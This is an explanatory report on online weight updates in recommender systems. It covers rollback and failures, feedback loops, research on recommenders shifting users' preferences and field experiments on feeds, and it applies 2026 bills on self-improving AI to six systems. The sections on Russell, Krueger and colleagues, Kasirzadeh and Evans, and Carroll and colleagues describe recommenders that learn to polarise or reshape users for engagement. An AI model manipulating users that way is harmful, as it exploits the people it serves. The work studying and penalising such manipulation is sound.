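Engineers test new model designs for longer than new weights. Yandex's pipeline can feed several models from the same stream of listening events, so candidate designs learn continuously alongside the deployed one. Each candidate has its own filters and rule for grouping events into sessions. Engineers can see whether a design that did well on stored data stays stable when it learns from live data.

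The next stage is usually a test on a small share of real traffic. Kuaishou tested TAGR for several weeks on 10% of its traffic, or more than 40 million users, and measured a 16.1% gain in revenue over the existing system. Because the model kept learning during the trial, the result is good evidence about Kuaishou's way of producing weights, but not direct evidence about the particular weights that users get a month later.

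*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) sets out a procedure for running such a trial automatically on a retrained model. If the trial share is 5%, the new model answers one request in every block of 20, and the old model answers the rest. The software keeps each prediction in a queue until the correct answer arrives. The new model replaces the old one if its results are good enough, and otherwise the software discards it. The software also tracks a measure that it can compute before the answers arrive, so it can withdraw a bad model early.

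### Undoing an update

Rollback means replacing the current weights with an earlier saved version. *The Missing Piece in Complex Analytics* (2014) proposed keeping a history of versions to make this easy for operators.

A useful checkpoint has to contain the training state as well as the weights. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) defines a streaming recommender's checkpoint this way, and its training state includes the optimiser's running statistics and the learning-rate schedule. Google's click model, for example, lowers a weight's learning rate as the sum of its squared gradients, n, grows. If n was 100 before the faulty gradient of −45.6, it is about 2,180 afterwards. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the learning rate falls from 0.0091 to 0.0021. If an operator restored the weight but not n, that weight would learn at less than a quarter of its former speed.

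Rollback also discards whatever the model has correctly learned since the checkpoint. ByteDance's engineers expected to need frequent checkpoints because their model's weights change every minute, but found that one a day was enough. In their example, a model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one fails about every ten days. Each machine holds the entries of about 15,000 of the service's 15 million daily users, so a failure erases at most a day of what the model has learned about those users. Liu and colleagues write that a model from the previous day works "embarrassingly well".

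That calculation covers a broken machine, but broken data is harder to recover from. If the trainer returns to an earlier checkpoint and rereads the same queue, it will learn the same mistake, so someone has to repair or remove the faulty examples first. If the feature is still arriving in the wrong units, the old version will also make bad predictions. If users' tastes have really changed, the old version will be less accurate than the one it replaces.

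LiveUpdate's normal schedule includes a form of rollback. Each serving machine takes a full set of weights from the trainer every hour, which limits how far a bad local correction can build up.

### Failures on record

Companies seldom publish their failures. Most of the accounts below come from papers in which engineers describe a fault that their new design fixes, so faults that nobody fixed, or that a company found embarrassing, are probably missing.

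The clearest failure of learning itself comes from Kuaishou's TAGR, which learns partly by predicting what users do next and partly by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 candidate ads for a request, a separate model scores them for likely engagement and revenue, and the trainer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The engineers first trained TAGR for 20,000 steps without reinforcement learning, and the loss on users' real behaviour fell from about 5.5 to 1.7. When they then ran both methods continuously, the loss swung between about 1.5 and 2.0 and settled around 1.68. The reinforcement learning updates were interfering with what the model had learned from users.

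The engineers solved this by alternating short bursts of reinforcement learning with ordinary training. The loss settled at 1.53, at a third of the training cost. They also added a reward for candidates that resemble what the user actually did next, to keep the model from drifting towards ads that only the scoring model favoured. This compared training methods, so it is evidence of a real instability but not of harm to users.

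Learning also failed at Roblox, where poor thumbnails could fill a page between updates. At Gmail, spammers submitted false reports to try to make the filter learn the wrong thing.

The faults in Meta's Instagram Reels recommendations came from ordinary software. According to Na and colleagues, the earlier system delivered stored representations of videos to the serving machines by more than one route. One route sent updates for new videos within about five minutes. Another replaced the whole set every hour, using data that could be hours old. Each hourly replacement overwrote fresh entries with staler ones, making the recommendations less up to date. This continued until Meta replaced the design in late 2025, though Na and colleagues do not say when it began.

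Freezing the weights would not have prevented this, because Meta would still have had to compute a representation for each new video, and the hourly replacement could still have overwritten it.

The old system also gave the model different data in training and in use, because the two drew on separate sources and some features were missing or out of date in one of them. The model's loss was 12.1% higher on live predictions than in training for one task and 5.2% higher for another. The new design cut these gaps to 1.6% and 3.4%. The old system also put people who had just posted at a disadvantage, because it had a stored representation for only 10% to 20% of videos less than 15 minutes old and gave the rest a fixed low score. After the change, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled in one part of the system's recommendations.

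Online learning can also make the effects of a software bug outlast the bug. The switch from days to hours and the logging error at MSN, which recorded editors' choices as the algorithm's own, were both ordinary bugs. A frozen model recovers as soon as someone fixes the bug, but in an online learner the effects may stay in the weights until later training or a rollback removes them. This is probably the most common hazard that operators face from online updating itself, and it is why they need checkpoints as well as bug fixes.

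### What people approve

People at Yandex Music control the model through the design of its training loop, since they do not approve individual versions. They decide what the model should predict, which sessions to exclude, how long to wait for a listener's reaction and how large each training step may be.

Engineers' decisions about how a model is trained and used often affect users more than any single update does. Kuaishou's engineers multiply the importance of each training example by three factors: how strongly the user reacted, how valuable that user is to advertisers over time, and how much revenue the ad is likely to bring. Their commercial choice makes the model learn more from some users than from others, and no weight update can change that choice. They have also used about twenty versions of the rule for choosing among candidate codes, and can change the rule while the system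 is running.

People are less likely to notice slow change than sudden change. If software compares each version only with the one before, a steady decline can pass every test because each step is too small to fail. Comparing the current model with one from last week, or with a simple baseline, would reveal the decline, but someone has to set up that comparison.

When an alarm goes off, engineers can stop the trainer and leave the service running. The serving machines then keep using the last weights they received, so the recommender is a frozen model until someone restarts the updates. How much this worsens the recommendations depends on the product, and the effect would be large for a news policy like MSN's, which goes out of date within a day.

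## Feedback loops and influence on users

A rollback restores a model's earlier weights, but it cannot undo changes the model caused in its users. The strongest argument that online learning is a distinct hazard rests on this limit. A recommender chooses what people see, which may change what they want. Their reactions become training data, and the next update favours whatever got more clicks. If some of those clicks came from people whose tastes the recommender had changed, the update makes it more likely to change tastes in the same way. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a streaming recommender can repeat the cycle many times a day. A frozen model can also influence people, but it cannot learn new ways to do so after release.

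### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put forward the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the central passage. Russell writes that the way for an algorithm to maximise click-through is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. Predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click, and Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

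The argument needs four premises:

1. Recommendations can change what a person wants.
2. Some of these changes lead the person to click more.
3. Training credits a recommendation with the clicks that come later, as well as with the click on the recommended item itself.
4. The training data is varied enough for the algorithm to find the recommendations that produce such changes.

Which posts a recommender learns to show can depend on whether its training credits a post for later clicks. Suppose a reader clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, but seeing eight right-wing posts would irritate the reader enough to raise the click rate on left-wing posts to 75%. Over 30 posts, a feed of only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average, while a feed of eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones gets 17.3 (0.8 + 16.5). A model trained on each click separately keeps showing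 left-wing posts because their immediate click rate is higher. Only a model trained on total clicks can learn to show the right-wing posts first.

The click models described earlier learn from one showing at a time, so they do not meet this condition. YouTube's reinforcement learning model comes closer, since its reward added up several hours of a viewer's activity. Russell has also made a version of the claim that fits such systems better. According to Computing's *Social media*, he argued in his BBC Reith Lectures that the algorithm, whose objective is to keep the user on the platform for as long as possible, "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind.

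### Interests that grow with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if seeing an item changes a person's interest in it. In its simulation, interest is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), as in Google's click model. A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by δ.

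Suppose δ is 0.01 and μ starts at 0.5, so the user at first clicks 62% of the time. Clicks outnumber non-clicks, so μ tends to rise, which makes clicks more frequent. Ignoring chance, μ reaches about 3.7 after 500 showings, and the user clicks 97.5% of the time. A user who starts at −0.5 goes just as far the other way and ends up clicking 2.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move without limit from where they began. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if a system keeps showing the same item.

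The recommender's design affects how fast users' interests change. Jiang and colleagues ran five designs for 5,000 rounds each, showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Interests changed most slowly when items were chosen at random. They changed faster under the upper confidence bound method, faster still under Thompson sampling, and faster than that under an "oracle" that always knew the user's current interests. They changed fastest under an "optimal oracle", which ranked items by δ, the size of the change that showing each item would cause.

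The values of δ never change, so the optimal oracle always uses the same ranking. In this simulation, that fixed ranking drove a user's interests to extremes sooner than the algorithms that learned from clicks did. This result does not predict how real products behave, because no company knows each user's δ, and the learning algorithms were slower partly because they used some showings for exploration. But it does show that a feedback loop between a recommender and a user can run even when the recommender's weights don't change.

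Adding new items slowed the drift. When the pool of items grew in proportion to the number of rounds, the drift stopped under random choice and both bandit methods, but not under the two oracles. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe users' interests directly, which makes their model hard to check against real people.

### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

A feedback loop can also change a model's weights. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, a forecast of light traffic on a road can send enough drivers there to cause a jam. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produced leaves it unchanged.

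Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple formula for the loop, with video recommendation as the example. A platform shows videos more prominently if it predicts that people will watch them for longer, and the prominence itself adds to the watch time:

average watch time = s + β × predicted watch time

Here s is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the effect of the video's quality, and β is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining sets the new prediction to the average that the old prediction produced. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 2 minutes and that the first model wrongly predicts 10 minutes:

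| Feedback β | First prediction | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 13 | 16.3 | 19.9 | grows without limit |
| 1.1, with a penalty of 0.5 | 10 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5 |

When feedback is weak, retraining corrects most of the initial mistake, but when it is strong, each new version exaggerates the last. In the bottom row, a penalty on large predictions divides each new prediction by 1.5. Hardt proves that in this model a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle, however strong the positive feedback.

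A frozen model would keep predicting 10 minutes in every row. At a β of 0.5, people would watch for 7 minutes, and the model would never correct the error. At 1.1 they would watch for 13 minutes, but the prediction would not rise further. So freezing prevents a runaway loop, but it also prevents the correction that retraining brings when feedback is weak.

The predictions can settle and still give a poor ranking. If feedback differs between videos, each prediction settles at s/(1 − β), provided β is below 1. A thoughtful video with an s of 3 minutes and a β of 0.1 ends at 3.3 minutes. A trivial one with an s of 2 minutes and a β of 0.5 ends at 4 minutes, so it ranks higher even though people would watch it for less time if the platform promoted neither.

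An operator can estimate the strength of the feedback, β, from two retrainings. In the top row, the prediction falls by 3 and then by 1.5, so β is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The method fails if quality or feedback changes between versions, as both probably do on a busy platform. Hardt's analysis applies to any retraining interval, so the same sequence could occur whether a company updates its model every ten minutes or every month. A shorter interval speeds up the sequence if users react quickly enough for their new behaviour to appear in the data.

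### Hidden incentives and the outer loop

In Hardt's formula, the prediction changes people's behaviour as a side effect. Russell makes the stronger claim that training favours changing people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when that happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. A system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, and an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

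Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. They built two simple tests to find out which algorithms leave it hidden. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes all the error on the first number one round later.

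The other test resembles a prisoner's dilemma played against one's own previous move. Cooperating lowers the player's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A player that always defects scores −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates scores 0. Krueger and colleagues trained learners only on the current round's reward, so a learner that behaves as intended should defect.

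Ordinary training passed both tests, and learners almost never sacrificed the present for the future. The results changed when the researchers added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which works as follows:

1. Train several copies of the model side by side for a set number of steps.
2. Replace the worst-performing 20% of the copies with duplicates of the best 20%.
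3. Randomly adjust settings such as the learning rate, and repeat.

A copy that happens to cooperate does better a round later, so it is more likely to survive and multiply. The outer loop selects for long-run results even though no copy trains on them. With large populations, learners often failed both tests. Learners also failed in the prisoner's dilemma under a different outer loop, which rewarded the total over several steps.

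This kind of influence sometimes appeared without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated when earlier cooperation had already created a good state, and it therefore overestimated the value of cooperating. Training a model only on immediate rewards makes this influence less likely but does not rule it out.

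Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. With 20 learners, for example, the researchers run 20 copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next round for whichever learner arrives there, and gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

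The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article on a topic always increased the reader's interest in that topic, and readers used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way also caused more change than equally accurate learners trained without it. Context swapping did not work well here, so it remains unproven outside the simplest settings.

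Krueger and colleagues built this environment so that recommendations would change readers, and the experiment measures only how much the outer loop adds. Real companies have something like an outer loop, because engineers compare designs in live tests and keep those that raise measures such as long-term use. If a design does well because it makes people more predictable, the company may adopt it without knowing why it did well. This selection would continue even if each version's weights were fixed while it was in use.

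### Recommenders trained for long-run engagement

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) more directly simulated the case that Russell describes. They trained a Q-learning recommender that showed each user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each post from the opposing side raised the user's chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. One of the five simulated users started with the click rates in the example above, 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for right-wing ones.

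For users on either side, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It inferred the user's leanings during about the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, despite their low click rates. In the second half it showed posts that the now more partisan user wanted. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully change. The same phases appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

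Kasirzadeh and Evans obtained these results by running the finished policy for 10,000 sessions per user. The recommender had learned its strategy in training and needed no further training to use it. It identified and polarised each user by responding to their clicks so far in the session, which were part of its input.

A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then kept showing the source with the best click rate. An operator could therefore have achieved similar engagement without the manipulation, but repeated training runs still ended with the polarising policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a heavily simplified model of polarisation, so their result shows that an algorithm can learn the strategy if the effect exists, but not that algorithms do so on real platforms.

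In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a recommender trained for long-run engagement with a "myopic" one trained for immediate engagement. They represented preferences as points on a circle and made simulated users choose more consistently when their preferences lay in certain parts of it, so a recommender gained by shifting users' preferences there.

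They scored the items users chose against each user's preferences at the time, which measures engagement, and against the user's initial preferences. They also scored the items against "natural" preferences, the ones the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
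| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by changing what users liked. Judged by users' original preferences, the items it recommended had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to their original preferences and reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%.

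Carroll and colleagues say they designed their simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that this may not happen in real settings. The two unpenalised recommenders in the simulation differed only in the time horizon of their reward. A click model that updates every minute on immediate clicks has less incentive to manipulate users than a frozen model trained for long-run engagement. Chatbots trained on user approval raise similar questions.

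### Experiments on real feeds

Evidence from real platforms is more mixed. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on how users felt about the other political side over up to three months.

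*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment with 23,377 US Facebook users, run from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers reduced how much one group saw from politically like-minded sources. They did not find that such sources polarised people.

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests one reason such tests might miss an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. Turning it off had no significant effect on their political views, which matches the Facebook result.

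Turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed shifted some of their political views. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, those who switched moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take an average person to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not significantly change party allegiance or hostility towards the other side.

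Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching the algorithm off. The lasting change was in the list of accounts each person followed, and freezing or rolling back X's model weights would not remove accounts from that list.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one. Users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts the engagement algorithm selected. In an August summary of research on X, Stanford (2026) reports that the platform's "For You" feed favoured posts that conflicted with the values users said they held. The researchers attribute this to engagement-based ranking, since people are more likely to engage with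 posts they disagree with.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025) reports two experiments on 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, software moved hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down in their feeds. Showing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more made them about two points colder.

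A larger team tested several alternative rankings on several platforms for six months with 9,386 people. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, reports a change in polarization of 0.03 standard deviations and calls it small. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile.

Some researchers have studied YouTube with "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate viewers. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 of them. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics. As the accounts followed more recommendations, a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts, though the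 videos did not become meaningfully more extreme ideologically. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, created six fictional users, from far left to far right, and found that recommendations leaned left overall.

A sock puppet has no opinions to change, so these audits measure what YouTube recommends, not how it affects viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested real people on a site built to resemble YouTube. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, recommendations designed to create filter bubbles had little effect on political views. But according to Penn's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, which is too short to test a slow change in tastes.

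### The missing comparison

These experiments compare one way of ranking posts with another, or a ranked feed with a chronological one. They are evidence that ranking can influence people, usually by a small amount over weeks or months. None compares a frozen model with a continuously updated one, so they cannot show how much of that influence depends on weight updates.

No published study appears to compare the effects of frozen and updated versions of the same recommender on users' opinions or tastes. The closest is Pinterest's live test, described earlier, in which a regularly retrained model kept people more engaged than a fixed one, but Pinterest measured only engagement. *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022) looks for changes in users, but both models in its four-week live test kept learning throughout. In that test, a new training method raised a measure of users'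 enjoyment by 0.12%, and some of the gains grew over time, which the researchers took as a sign that users were adapting to the recommendations.

A proper experiment would start two groups of users with the same model weights, objective and inputs, then freeze the model for one group and keep updating it for the other, using only that group's data. It would survey both groups for several months. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) addresses the problem that arises when two versions train on pooled data. Each version learns from the other's users, so the test no longer measures the difference between the versions.

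### Freezing an engagement-trained ranker

Without such an experiment, the best available approach is to work out which harms would remain if an operator froze the weights. In an invented example, a video app ranks clips by the predicted chance of a click. Its model gives angry political clips a basic score of 10% and cooking clips 9%, then adds half a percentage point for each clip of the same kind among the last ten the user watched.

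A new user sees angry clips first because the engineers trained the model to predict clicks. If they had trained it to predict which clips people would later call worth watching, the basic scores might be 5% for angry clips and 8% for cooking clips, and cooking would come first. The frozen model would keep whichever bias its training objective had produced.

If the user then watches six angry clips and four cooking clips, the scores become 13% and 11%. The personalised input has doubled the gap without any change in the weights, and deleting the user's history would restore the original scores.

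Suppose the operator lets the model learn again, and the users who watch the most angry clips supply most of the data. The basic score for angry clips might rise to 11%, so a user with no history would start with a gap of two points instead of one. Updates thus spread the effect of some people's behaviour to everyone, including new users.

| Harm | Main source | If the weights are frozen |
|---|---|---|
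| The feed favours posts that people react to but do not value | Objective | It continues |
| Recommendations narrow around what a person has recently watched | Personalised inputs | It continues |
| A learned sequence of posts makes a person more predictable | Long-run objective, carried out through the inputs | A strategy learned earlier continues, but the model learns no new ones |
| Creators and politicians adapt their posts to the ranking | Objective and human behaviour | It continues |
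| A self-fulfilling prediction grows with each new version | Updates | It stops growing, but any existing error remains |
| The model gradually comes to differ from the version that people tested | Updates | It stops |

The evidence is strongest for the objective's share of the influence on users, because experimenters have changed how feeds rank posts and measured the effect on people. There is less evidence for inputs. Pinterest measured the slight narrowing of topics described earlier, and simulations with fixed weights also produce narrowing. For updates, the evidence consists of mathematical models and simulations whose designers assumed that recommendations change people. Nobody can yet estimate the three shares as percentages for a real platform.

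The shares also interact, because updates depend on an objective to define which changes count as improvements. Faster learning with a poor objective produces a poor feed sooner, while the same updates with a better objective would help to correct it.

Creators adapt to what a ranker rewards, which creates another feedback loop even if the model's weights never change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* notes that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A frozen ranker would keep rewarding that style, and creators may learn to exploit it more easily because it doesn't change, just as spammers do with a frozen filter.

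Freezing does have one clear advantage for studying influence on users. Carroll and colleagues propose that, before releasing a new recommender, companies use past data to estimate how it would change people's preferences. The estimate applies to a particular set of weights, so if the weights change every ten minutes, the operator has to repeat it or show that small updates cannot add up to a large change in the recommender's effects.

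## What proposed bans and existing rules would cover

Campaigners and legislators wrote the main 2026 proposals on self-improving AI with systems far more capable than a recommender or a spam filter in mind. None of the proposals appears to explicitly forbid online weight updates. Some use phrases such as "self-improve" that could describe a click model, and not all of these phrases are defined.

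### What the proposals would forbid

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the broadest wording. More than 900 people have signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Under one of its principles, developers must not design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", copy themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This principle applies to "AI systems" in general, whereas the declaration's demand for an off-switch applies only to "powerful" ones. The principle also covers what a system is able to do, so a recommender with an automatic trainer would count even while the trainer was switched off.

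The other items on that list are all potential catastrophes, which suggests the drafters were not thinking of music recommendations. The Future of Life Institute's text of the declaration (2026) also states that the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The wording would matter more if a legislature copied it into law.

A more general idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. An open-loop system carries out its plan regardless of the result, like a toaster on a timer, while a closed-loop system measures the result and adjusts, like a thermostat. Some AI-safety writers would restrict AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that involves a person, because a person who has to make each improvement can also decide not to. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a ban on online learning, which is one way of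 closing the loop.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has proposed banning the use of AI to improve other AI. Taken literally, the ban would cover the ordinary technique of training a model on targets supplied by a larger "teacher" model. Yandex Music's recommender is trained partly this way.

ControlAI also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would curb systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be able to improve itself, but the bill's test is whether a system could defeat the authorities, so it would not cover spam filters.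 Private members' bills like this one rarely become law.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Google's click model estimates click rates better than people do, but that is a single task. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules. The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026) reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations.

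Another part of the bill, whose scope is less certain, would ban any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Mollenkamp (2026), in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, reports that these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and one is enough for the ban to apply. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

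"Modify its own functions" has two readings. In mathematics, a click model is a function that turns a description of an ad into a probability, and each weight update changes that function. In ordinary English, a system's functions are the jobs it does, and weight updates don't change a click model's job of predicting clicks. The second reading fits the rest of the list much better. Updating a click model also could not plausibly lead to superintelligence, but that would exempt click models only if a listed trait must also meet the general definition.

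Engineers would still want a clearer text, since the penalties reach 20 years in prison and, as Schlangen notes, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. American courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favour, but a company might not want to rely on that.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act has narrower wording. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it targets AI that recursively improves itself and AI that, acting alone, changes its own core goals, containment or shutdown controls. Developers could not build either kind until federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved the work. Recursive self-improvement means AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. A click model gets better at predicting clicks but not at learning, because engineers set its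 update rule.

California legislators announced several bills on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that they include a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". More detailed accounts suggest the moratorium would be narrower than this phrase, which sounds as broad as the declaration.

State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would pause the development of recursive self-improvement,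 according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

None of these bills is law. Any US federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Casar has said he wants a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. How that bill defines the term would matter a great deal, because Schlangen points out that the September bill uses it once and never defines it.

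### Whether an update counts as self-modification

A training program may update a streaming recommender's weights every ten minutes, following rules that engineers wrote. One can say that the model modifies itself, since no person chooses the new weights, or that the engineers modify it using software. The answer depends on what "the system" includes. The model alone only returns predictions, but the whole service, with its logs and trainer, changes its own weights. The location of the training doesn't settle the question, because the LiveUpdate design trains on the same machines that serve recommendations and this doesn't make it more independent. A more useful test is whether the model's own output decides what the change will be. An AI agent that writes new training code for itself, or picks the data and starts the training run, passes that test even if engineers gave it permission. A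 click model fails the test, although its predictions influence which ads it later learns from. A contextual bandit comes closer because it deliberately chooses what to learn about, but it cannot change its objective or learning rule. By this test, routine updates in advertising and recommendation are not self-modification. A law that uses the term should define it so that courts do not have to guess its meaning.

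### Six systems under each wording

The table applies the wordings to six systems. The literal ban prohibits any change to a deployed system's weights that is driven by data from its use, whatever the system's size or purpose. "Arguable" means a reasonable reader could conclude either that the wording covers the system or that it doesn't.

| System | Literal ban | Declaration ("autonomously self-improve") | Closed-loop restriction | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Khanna and California bills |
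|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online ad model | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Personal spam filter | Yes | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely | No |
| Contextual bandit | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Streaming recommender | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Daily batch retrain | Yes, unless each version counts as a new system | Arguable if no one approves versions | Yes if no one approves versions | Unlikely | No |
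| Frozen recommender that reads user history | No | Unlikely | Yes | No | No |

The last column could change once the bills have final definitions. The federal superintelligence bill is marked "unlikely" rather than "no" because of its phrase about modifying functions. Its pause on advanced AI would not cover these systems at their present size.

If a rule treats each version produced by daily batch retraining as a new system, an operator can avoid the ban by stopping one copy of the model and starting another. A streaming recommender could do that every ten minutes. If the rule treats the new version as the same system, it also covers monthly and yearly retraining, because the same logic applies at any interval. It could then stop a chatbot company from replacing a model with a successor trained partly on users' feedback. To prevent both results, the rule would need to set a minimum interval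 between versions or require a person to approve each one.

The word counts in Paul Graham's personal spam filter serve as its weights, so a literal ban on self-modification would apply to someone who presses "delete as spam" on a home computer. Every downloaded copy of a filter like SpamBayes learns separately, so enforcement would be close to impossible. People who obeyed the ban would have filters that got worse as spam changed.

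The closed-loop restriction is harder to apply to this filter because a person supplies every correction. But that person only labels mail, and does not review the filter or decide whether its new counts are safe. If labelling mail counts as having a human in the loop, clicking on an ad might count too, and the restriction would cover very little.

**The contextual bandit.** A simple bandit can run on a formula that never changes. In the earlier upper confidence bound example, an article with four clicks in 30 showings scored 0.316. Another showing without a click would change only the counts, but it would lower the score to 0.309. An engineer could say that the formula is frozen and that the 4 and the 30 are database inputs, like a user's history. A regulator could reply that these counts are the learned numbers that determine what the system shows. Unless a ban's definitions cover such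 counts, an operator could comply with its literal wording by storing the learned numbers somewhere else.

A frozen recommender that reads user history would be legal under a literal ban but probably not under the closed-loop restriction. It recommends a video, detects whether the user watches it and adjusts its next recommendation, so it changes its behaviour in response to results without any training process. The closed-loop wording would also cover self-driving cars and industrial controllers, some of which have used neural networks since the 1990s. A narrower version, restricted to AI that improves itself or trains other AI, would allow this recommender.

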